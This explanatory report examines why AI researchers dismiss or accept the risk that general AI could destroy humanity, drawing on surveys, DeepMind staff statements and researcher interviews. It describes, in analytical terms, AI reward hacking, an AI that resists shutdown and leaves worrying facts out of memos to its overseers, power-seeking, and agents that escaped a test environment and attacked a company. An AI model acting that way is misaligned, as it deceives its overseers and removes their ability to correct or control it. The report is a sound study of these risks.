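# Why AI researchers dismiss or accept the risk that general AI could destroy humanity, and what DeepMind's staff have said

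## The claim, the positions people take on it, and who DeepMind's staff are

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day kill every human being. Many of their colleagues think this is impossible, too unlikely to matter, or a distraction from the harm AI systems already do. The dispute is about general AI (often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence), an AI system that can do roughly all the cognitive work a human can. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI's large-scale risks, traces the worry from the fiction of Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, in 1951, and Norbert Wiener, in 1960. Wiener feared that people would struggle to give a machine the purpose they intended. Today some people who voice this worry run or work for the companies trying to build general AI. DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, has been trying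 to build it since 2010.

In this report, extinction risk is the probability that AI kills all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's stated probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, and people who quote one often don't say which outcomes they are counting or over what period. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that the figure typically refers to extinction within this century. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, consider the next few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom. They don't count a world in which AI systems hold political power but leave people mostly free in their private lives. Someone who expects that world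 could report a high p(doom) under the definition above and a low one under theirs.

### The argument in four steps

Philosophers have divided the argument for extinction risk in several ways. Joe Carlsmith's version, a standard one, has six premises, while Cappelen and his co-authors use two. Four steps are enough to show where people stop accepting the argument.

The first step is that general AI is possible and that someone will build it. Definitions of general AI differ. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, means a system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, plan for a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. Others disagree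 at this step. One expert who answered a survey by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, wrote: "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Someone can believe this about current methods and still think a later method will work. The step would also fail if humanity banned the research, so someone who expects a ban may have a very low p(doom) while taking the danger entirely seriously.

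Next, general AI may come to exceed humans. Superintelligence is the usual word for an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Shah and his colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at the human level. The most discussed route is recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI systems to build more capable ones, then use those to build the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". In the DeepMind paper, the mechanism is more prosaic. AI automates research, which yields more AI systems and more efficient ones, and these automate more research. Cappelen and colleagues add that the argument may not depend on superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons could be dangerous enough.

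The third step is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers do not write goals into a modern system line by line. They reward behaviour during training and hope that the right goal forms. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of the argument, gives examples of two ways in which this goes wrong:

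- The reward can miss what the developers wanted. Researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.
- The reward can be right and the system can still learn the wrong lesson from it. An agent that trained on opening chests with keys came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

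These are toy examples, and Thorstad thinks they show less than people take from them. A system that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would also count as misaligned, but the argument works only if the misalignment is so severe that the system would accept the end of human control in pursuit of its goals. Shah and his colleagues use "misaligned" more narrowly than most. They apply it to an AI system that knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, though they interpret "knowingly" broadly.

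Finally, it may be impossible to stop a more capable agent that has other goals. The argument for this relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Suppose developers ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible. It can't do this if somebody switches it off, and it could work faster with more computers, more money and, in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, more people with tumours to experiment on. It would have these incentives even if nobody had given it a wish to survive or any hostility to humans. If it also plans better than the people overseeing it, they may not notice what it is doing, or may be unable to prevent it.

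Thorstad makes a good objection to this last step. The fact that power would help an agent does not mean that the agent will seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower everyone. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well. Defenders therefore have to show that AI systems would lack such competing concerns or hold them too weakly, so the argument depends mostly on the third step.

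A chain of this kind invites multiplication. Growiec and Prettner, who work with "transformative AI" (a slightly higher bar than general AI), let p₁ stand for the chance that it arrives, p₂ for the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ for the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ for the chance that initially good goals later go wrong and cannot be corrected. Then:

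p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is set to one half, the chance of doom is about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues instead list four ways humanity could survive: the science stalls, governments ban the research, the systems turn out to have tolerable goals, or people reliably catch and disable the bad ones. If each has a one-half chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of doom is 6.25%. So two people who are equally unsure can report 6% and 19% because they divide the question differently. If each way of surviving is given a 90% chance instead, the chance of doom is one in ten thousand, and at 10% it is about 66%.

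Some routes to catastrophe do not require all of these steps. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the central problem is the power that superintelligence would confer, whoever wields it. A cult that wanted to end the world could ask an obedient system to design a virus. He believes many people mistakenly reject the whole risk because they find a machine takeover implausible. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts sudden takeover with gradual damage to economic and political institutions, until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. A researcher who dismisses "rogue AI" has not necessarily taken a position on deliberate misuse or gradual damage.

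### Five positions, and two words that blur them

Researchers who dismiss the extinction risk may think it is nil, negligible, or not worth attention. Those who accept it think it is large enough to call for action, though they may disagree about the exact probability.

| Position | What a person who holds it thinks | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | At least one step of the argument cannot happen | Dismissal: the risk is nil |
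| Possible but negligible | Every step could happen, but all of them together are too unlikely to plan for | Dismissal: the risk is negligible |
| Real but less urgent than present harms | The risk may be substantial, but effort should go elsewhere first | Dismissal: not worth attention now |
| Real and a priority | The risk calls for serious work today | Acceptance |
| Near certain | Catastrophe is what will happen if developers carry on | Acceptance |

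The top two rows differ little in practice. Growiec and Prettner give the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as a confident 0% in their text and as below 0.01% in their table. They took the table's estimates from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, so these are reported remarks and not the results of a careful interview. The same list puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, above 95%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found extreme confidence hard to justify in either direction.

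"Real but less urgent" is the easiest position to misclassify. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) is an example. It advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more pressing AI harms, but also insists that the existential risk must eventually be faced. Part of its case was that the AI agents of mid-2025 were nowhere near doing AI research. That premise has quickly become dated, but a person could drop it and still rank present harms first. The signatories of a one-sentence statement in 2023 ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which places them roughly in the row below this one in the table.

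Classifying someone as sceptical or alarmed about AI risk requires knowing both how likely they think catastrophe is and what they think should be done about it. An engineer who puts the chance that AI kills everyone this century at 5% doesn't expect it to happen, so a journalist can fairly list her among the sceptics. But she may also think a 5% chance of eight billion deaths is unacceptable, which would put her among the alarmed. Cappelen and colleagues treat 5% as a significant risk, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that even low probabilities justify heavy spending on safety. The same engineer may still ignore the risk if she thinks that nothing she could do today would lower it, or that she should work on biased hiring software instead.

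People's beliefs, public statements and actions can also differ from one another. Growiec and Prettner observe that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned probabilities of roughly 10 to 25% in interviews while their companies went on building. They may not mean it, but someone who believes that the technology is coming anyway and will be safer in his hands could act the same way. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on filmed interviews with staff of the big AI companies, reports that Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not think his work directly lowered it. In the same series, his colleague Mary Phuong tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Money can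 bias opinion in either direction. Nielsen, however, doubts that self-interest explains much of the disagreement, because many worried people have given up fortunes and those who are not worried presumably want to stay alive.

### DeepMind and the people who speak from it

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met in 2009, when Legg was a researcher at University College London. Suleyman was a political activist and a childhood friend of Hassabis. According to TIME, they aimed to solve intelligence by developing AGI and then apply it to humanity's problems. Many people then thought general AI was far-fetched science fiction, Hassabis later recalled in a note to staff. Google bought the company in 2014, but DeepMind stayed in London and kept significant independence, according to Quartz's *What is Google DeepMind*. In April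 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, an AI research group that had worked inside Google since 2011. Hassabis would lead the merged unit (Google DeepMind 2023), and Legg, who had been chief scientist, became chief AGI scientist.

"DeepMind thinks" is therefore a phrase to distrust. At least five kinds of voice come out of the company:

- Company documents, such as published safety frameworks, record what the organisation will put its name to. They are poor evidence of what any one employee believes.
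- Executives, above all Hassabis and Legg, speak for themselves and for a business at the same time, and regulators, customers and recruits are all listening.
- The safety team consists of people whose job is to keep advanced AI from doing severe harm. They know the arguments best, and many of them would presumably not have taken the job if they thought the arguments silly.
- The other researchers build models, products and scientific tools. They are the largest group and the least heard, and their silence fits every row of the table above.
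- Former staff can speak without an employer's permission, though they may have left because they disagreed. Newspapers like to keep the old employer in the headline, as in CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

The categories overlap. The paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues appeared as Google DeepMind's approach, and its thirty authors are mostly safety researchers but include Legg. It is therefore a company document, a safety team's research and an executive's signed opinion. Alexander Turner, one of its core contributors, has since left DeepMind. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* reports that he told an audience in New Delhi there is a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years. It would be wrong to attribute that figure to the paper, or the paper's measured language to Turner today.

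The DeepMind staff who speak publicly are also not a representative sample of the people who work there. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those who answer, speak or are hired differ from those who do not. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the filmed interviews, says that it approached people through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Selection can also happen earlier, at the job interview. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he would often bring up with applicants how soon AGI might come and what dangers it might bring, to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". TIME also reported that some 600 employees, around a quarter of the company, had joined an internal community on AGI that Legg had started, which implies a staff of about 2,400 at the time. Members of that community were interested in general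 AI but could hold any view of its dangers.

Google employees outside DeepMind are another separate group, which includes Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, and the product teams that put DeepMind's models into Google's services. Google Brain's researchers were in this group until April 2023, when they became part of DeepMind, so whether one of them was on DeepMind's staff when making a remark can depend on its date.

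## Surveys of AI researchers: how many take the risk seriously

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts in 2012 and 2013 to find out how opinion was distributed, because some people fear that superintelligent AI will arrive within decades while others ignore the idea or consider it science fiction. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050.

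Many of the figures now cited come from a later series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The most recent answers date from December 2024.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The method has changed little from wave to wave. The researchers list everyone who has recently published at certain leading AI conferences and journals, write to each author whose address they can find, and pay those who answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the second and third waves. In 2022 the researchers wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 (17%) replied. In 2023 they added four more venues, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

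Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that Grace's team sent 19,874 invitations for the fourth wave and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they had 1,580 respondents. They published the results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers.

Respondents are asked about catastrophe twice. In one question, they assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than general AI. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

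The other question comes in several versions, which the researchers assign at random. In the basic version, respondents estimate how likely it is that future advances in AI will end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version limits the question to catastrophes that happen because humans cannot control advanced AI. A third, new in 2023, keeps the basic wording but adds a limit of 100 years. These were the answers in 2023:

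| What respondents estimated | Number who answered | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, supposing high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, basic wording | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the basic wording, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

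(Grace and her co-authors sometimes describe the last column as the share giving *more than* 10%. That cannot be right for the third row, because if 51% of people had gone above 10%, the median would have been above 10% as well.)

The survey wording covers both human extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, which is roughly what this report calls an existential catastrophe. None of these figures is therefore an estimate of extinction alone, and we can't tell how much of a respondent's 10% applies to each outcome.

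Respondents gave higher probabilities to AI ruining humanity because people cannot control it than to AI ruining humanity for any reason, although the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so some of the gap may be luck, but it suggests that mentioning lost control made the danger easier to imagine. The mean answer in the table's first row was 9%, against 16.2% for the basic wording, even though respondents were told to assume very powerful AI, which should if anything have raised their answers. Perhaps people give catastrophe a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes and can see the good ones listed beside it.

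*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for the version with the 100-year limit and 16.2% for the version without it. Respondents apparently placed most of the danger within the next century.

In the fourth wave, the basic wording of the question produced a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. SMARTmania reports the same median and a mean of 18%. Grace's team also pooled the answers to all three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 people who responded, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

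### Medians, means and a jump from 5% to 10%

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspaper headlines about the 2023 results reported that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. The 5% figure was a median, which doesn't show how widely the answers varied. Nearly half of the respondents to the basic question gave at least 10%.

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80%. The median, or middle of the list, is 5%, and the mean is 14.2%. Four of the ten say at least 10%. More than half of the mean comes from the one answer of 80%. If that answer were 20%, the mean would fall to 8.2% and the median would still be 5%. A reporter could truthfully write that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, that researchers on average see a 14% risk, or that 40% of them see a risk of 10% or more.

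*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the basic wording of the question in 2023, so some respondents must have given very high numbers. Using the mean gives these people more weight, which can be justified if they know something the others don't. There is also a case for using the median, since a handful of extreme answers cannot move it.

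But because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump. If the two invented researchers who said 5% now say 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises only from 14.2% to 15.2%.

This is a good reason not to read too much into the change between 2023 and 2024. The median for the basic wording doubled, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When the three 2023 versions are weighted by the number of people who answered each, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 51% a year later. Concern rose slightly. Between 2022 and 2023 it had fallen on the "extremely bad" question, where the share giving at least 10% dropped from 48% to 38% and the mean from 14% to 9%.

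The 2024 figures are also not a reliable guide to opinion today. The respondents answered about nineteen months before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That incident and the warnings after it may have changed many researchers' minds or very few.

A deeper problem with all of these numbers is that respondents may not have a stable probability in mind. In 2024 they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042. When they were asked about machines being able to do every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the even-chance date was 2098. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the experimenters asked. Those who saw examples of very unlikely events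 gave much lower estimates. AI researchers have more practice with probabilities and may be steadier, but a change in wording could easily account for the difference between 5% and 10%.

### The nine in ten who did not reply

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted never answered, and in principle they could all disagree with those who did. Let r be the share of invited people who reply, and s the share of repliers who put the risk at 10% or more. The true share among everyone invited is then between r × s, if none of the non-repliers would have put it that high, and r × s + (1 − r), if all of them would have.

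For the basic wording in 2023, 15% of the researchers replied and 47% of those put the risk at 10% or more, so the true share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. For the pooled questions of 2024, 10% replied and 51% of those put the risk at 10% or more, so the range is 5% to 95%. Without an assumption about how the others would have answered, almost any share is consistent with the surveys.

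The 51% would overstate the true share if researchers who see a risk of at least 10% were more likely to reply than the others. If they were twice as likely, which is plausible, the true share would be about 34%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%. For the true share to be 10%, around half of the concerned researchers would have to have replied, against one in eighteen of the rest, and that ninefold difference would need an explanation.

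Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, a defence of the method, argues that the difference is probably small. The 2023 invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because the subject came up. Payment (she mentions sending $50 to 2,000 people) should also have drawn in some respondents without strong feelings about AI's future.

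The headline figure did not come from AI safety enthusiasts answering the survey in large numbers, and her best evidence is the answers of people who had thought little about the matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest. Among those who said they had thought about these effects "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

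This convincingly answers the charge of bias, but if people who can barely remember thinking about a subject give the same median as everyone else, the median is weak evidence about that subject. It may reflect a general sense that new technology could go badly wrong, or the habit of writing 5% for anything that seems unlikely but possible. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, perhaps because they understood the danger better, or perhaps because they were already worried and read about it for that reason.

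Grace concedes some biases in who responded. Safety researchers were probably keener to take part, and she knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. Women replied at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, but their median estimates of the risk of extinction were higher, so a balanced sample might not have given lower estimates overall.

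Researchers at the leading AI companies have published less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names, and Portfolio reports that Grace's team think they are probably under-represented in the survey. This is a serious gap for a question about DeepMind. Even if everyone invited had replied, the survey would have covered university and ordinary industrial researchers better than the people building the largest models.

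### Surveys that asked about something else

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, social scientists at University College London, object to asking researchers for a probability of extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that this treats researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In the summer of 2024 they sent their own survey to 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. Instead of asking for a probability, they asked: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

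Only about 3% of the answers named existential risk, which did not make the top ten. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* calls this "a clear corrective" to the media's interest in extinction.

This figure shows that most AI researchers aren't preoccupied with extinction, but not that they dismiss the risk. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance can still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The figure also depends on how the coders sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, none of which got more than 11%, and counted "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately from existential risk. Together the four come to about 10%, or less if some answers fell into several categories. Combining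 categories also raises the totals for other worries, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

Researchers' main worries were the same in both surveys. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 83% of researchers chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. The figures were 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for powerful AI causing a catastrophe. Extinction ranked far down the list in both surveys, but nearly half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought that it, or something close to it, deserved serious concern.

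Grace has in turn criticised the London survey, putting its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for her own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The figures seem to differ because 7.6% of those invited started the survey, but only 4% gave responses that were used in the analysis. Either way, the share who didn't respond is larger than in any AI Impacts wave whose response rate is given above, so worst-case assumptions about non-respondents weaken the 3% figure at least as much as the 51% figure.

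The argument for extinction risk starts from the claim that general AI is coming, and researchers seem divided on that. In the London survey, which did not define general AI, 51% of respondents agreed that it is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), while those who did not were much more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). Most of those who expect general AI still named something other than existential risk or alignment as their main worry.

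#### Doubts about general AI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Sceptics of extinction risk often quote this number, but the respondents were doubting a method, not general AI itself. They may also have changed their minds about the method since, because the systems they were judging are now well out of date. In the same survey, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing general AI directly, which suggests they were not indifferent to the risks.

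The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that collects specific predictions about AI progress from AI experts, practised forecasters and the public, and then checks their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report. This is an advantage over AI Impacts, which mostly does not check how accurate its respondents have been. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the panel's experts in 71% of the forecasts, while the heads of the leading AI companies expect much more than the median expert does.

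A researcher who expects slow progress has less reason to hurry than an executive who expects general AI within a few years, but can still think the eventual danger is very large. Researchers and executives may disagree more about when general AI will arrive than about whether it would be dangerous.

#### Two earlier surveys that favour the sceptics

Grace and colleagues also report less alarming results from another survey. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022. Zhang's survey used almost the same list of outcomes for high-level machine intelligence, and the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys before and after it.

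In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots, whether they agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, out of a target population of 6,323, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

This is probably the best survey evidence for the claim that most researchers dismiss the risk. Nearly two thirds rejected the statement even though it set a lower bar than extinction, since a nuclear war might leave many survivors. But "plausible" has no fixed meaning, and two people who both put the chance at 3% could disagree about whether that is plausible. The statement also concerned decisions made *by* AI, so a respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a virus could still disagree with it. And the respondents answered in 2022,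 mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made their field famous that November.

### Asking people who work on AI safety

In 2021 Rob Bensinger surveyed staff at organisations with an interest in AI safety, including DeepMind, and received 44 responses. A reader who commented on Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* had written down a prediction beforehand, and the respondents' estimates of the risk were substantially higher than he expected. He ranked them about fourth highest among some fifteen earlier estimates. He correctly predicted that people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was warning about superintelligence long before the concern became popular, would give much higher numbers than the rest.

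These people selected themselves: safety staff have thought about AI risk more than most people, but they would probably be in a different line of work if they had concluded that the risk wasn't serious. People whose work touched on the subject also didn't all have the same reasons for replying to a short survey. The 44 responses, spread over several organisations, show that alarm was common in that circle in 2021, but not what DeepMind's staff, or even its safety team, thought.

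Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares put a version of the AI Impacts question to people who had come to a public talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard version included the assumption that companies would go largely unimpeded, and the surveys took place in different years, but much of the gap surely comes from who chooses to attend such a talk.

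The safety staff's view still deserves some weight. They are more worried than their colleagues because worried people are more likely to choose safety work, but that does not make them wrong. The sceptics have been selected too. People who decided that general AI might kill everyone could reasonably leave the field or never join it, and a survey of current AI researchers would then miss them and find less worry than if they had been in the field.

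### Do most researchers dismiss the risk?

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave a probability above zero to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, so at most 36% can have dismissed the risk in the sense of giving the bad outcomes zero probability. While 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were likelier than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction.

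If dismissing the risk means thinking it negligible, the share of researchers who dismiss it depends on what counts as negligible. On the same question, 58% gave at least 5%, so 42% count as dismissive if the threshold is 5%. If the threshold is 10%, most of the 2023 respondents count as dismissive on that wording, and about half of the 2024 respondents do on the pooled wordings. But even 5% is a high threshold for ignoring a risk to everyone's life, since few engineers would approve a bridge with a 5% chance of collapse.

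The third kind, thinking that the risk may be real but does not deserve attention now, has more support. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, which is a version of the misalignment step. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. They also seem to distrust other people's fears, since 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of the general public, and may well have been right about it, but this distrust helps explain why the field sounds so dismissive when so many of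 its researchers privately worry.

Respondents in 2023 considered eleven traits that leading AI systems might have in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median estimate below an even chance. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, so the typical respondent was least persuaded by the part of the argument that explains why AI might cause extinction other than by accident.

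Researchers are also divided on what should be done. In 2024, 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016, though the question covered research on any risk from AI, not only extinction. Asked what pace of progress over five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. AI Impacts did not offer stopping as an answer, so comparing the two results can't show whether opinion has changed, but the newer result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field has dismissed the danger.

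The surveys don't support the general claim that most AI researchers dismiss the risk. If dismissing it means giving it no weight, the claim is false of most people who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The surveys also don't show that most researchers think AI may well kill everyone. About half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a category of outcomes broader than extinction, and nobody knows how the nine tenths of invited researchers who didn't respond would have answered. None of the surveys reports a separate figure for DeepMind's staff, so they don't show how many of them take the risk seriously.

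## The reasons researchers give for dismissing the risk, and the replies

A survey can show that a researcher puts the risk at 1%, but not why. Two people have asked AI researchers for their reasons at greater length. Alexander Kruel, a blogger, did so by email in the early 2010s, and Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, by video call in 2022.

### Kruel's emails

Kruel published his interviews on LessWrong, a community blog whose readers mostly took superintelligence seriously already. According to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), the interviews appeared from 2011 to 2013. The series also reprints the email Kruel sent to researchers, in which he said that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic post, and wanted to know how they saw the risks. He asked everyone much the same questions, including one about the probability of human extinction as a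 result of "badly done AI", by which he meant a general AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved to be safe.

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees and concludes that most found human extinction implausible. Pat Hayes answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin said 0.001, and Peter Gacs said near 1%. Michael Littman, who works on systems that learn from reward, answered "epsilon", a mathematical term for an arbitrarily small quantity. Michael Dyer, by contrast, thought it certain that humans would lose their dominance, and that we would survive only if our "robot masters" kept some of us around. Shane Legg of DeepMind was also far more worried than most interviewees.

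The question assumed that someone had already built the dangerous kind of AI, so the difficulty of building it should not have lowered anyone's answer. Littman saw this and still answered epsilon, meaning a negligible probability. Others seem to have considered how hard such an AI would be to build. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, David Plaisted wrote that the problems of AI looked so hard that he wasn't worried. Peter Bentley, who thought a pot plant more likely to take over the world than an AI, wished the field were on track to build something as clever as a frog.

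Readers of the blog blamed the wording of the questions. They suspected that "human-level intelligence" made researchers think of robots in films, and Littman's replies support them. He complained that after every demonstration of a learning robot, somebody asked him whether it was the first step toward Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Some of the contempt in these interviews is for Skynet and is little evidence of what researchers think about misalignment. One version of the series' index page, *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, describes the series as "unreflective, poorly thought-out". That is too harsh, but a curt email about extinction probably did make researchers impatient.

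Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 0.01% and added, "Beyond that, who knows?" But he also gave a 90% chance that machines would be able to do around 80% of human jobs by 2100, and a 90% chance that such a machine could make itself superhuman within five years. Together, these answers imply that superhuman AI is likely this century but almost certain not to cause human extinction. One reader found the combination incongruous. Another defended it, arguing that people who automate jobs will build machines that fill orders for paperclips, not machines that try to maximise the number of paperclips in existence.

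Although Nilsson put the risk at one in ten thousand, he wanted more work on making AI safe. He thought spending on it should rise a little immediately and then "vastly" as general AI came closer, and that awareness of the risk was too low.

### Gates's interviews

Gates took a more careful approach. *Interviews*, the project's website, reports 97 conversations in February and March 2022, 92 of them with researchers chosen at random from those who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Gates's invitation did not mention AI safety. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which covers the first eleven transcripts published, describes paid video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. The participants were young (38 of the 97 were doctoral students), and about two thirds worked only in universities.

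Gates put two arguments to the researchers. In the first, somebody tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to express these goals mathematically, so the system ends up pursuing something slightly different, which is dangerous. The second is an example of instrumental convergence. The AI executive notices that its plans fail whenever people switch it off, so when its overseers want a one-page memo, it leaves out whatever might worry them.

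Researchers were split on both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the first, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Of the 91 who responded to the second, 55 accepted it at some point and 51 rejected it at some point. Many were evidently working out their views as they talked.

The people who rejected the first argument often said that ordinary AI development would solve the problem, or that testing would catch it before release. Some said that designers wouldn't choose such a harmful objective. Others said that humans manage despite being badly aligned with one another, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Against the second argument, they mostly said that designers would avoid creating the incentive, or that humans and other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse, and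 eleven thought that humanity faced worse large-scale risks.

Researchers' views may depend on the kind of AI they work with. By Gates's count, 57% of computer vision researchers never accepted the first argument, compared with 30% of those in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning systems, like the tomato-watering agent with the bucket on its head, regularly find ways to collect reward that their designers hadn't thought of. But each group had only about 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

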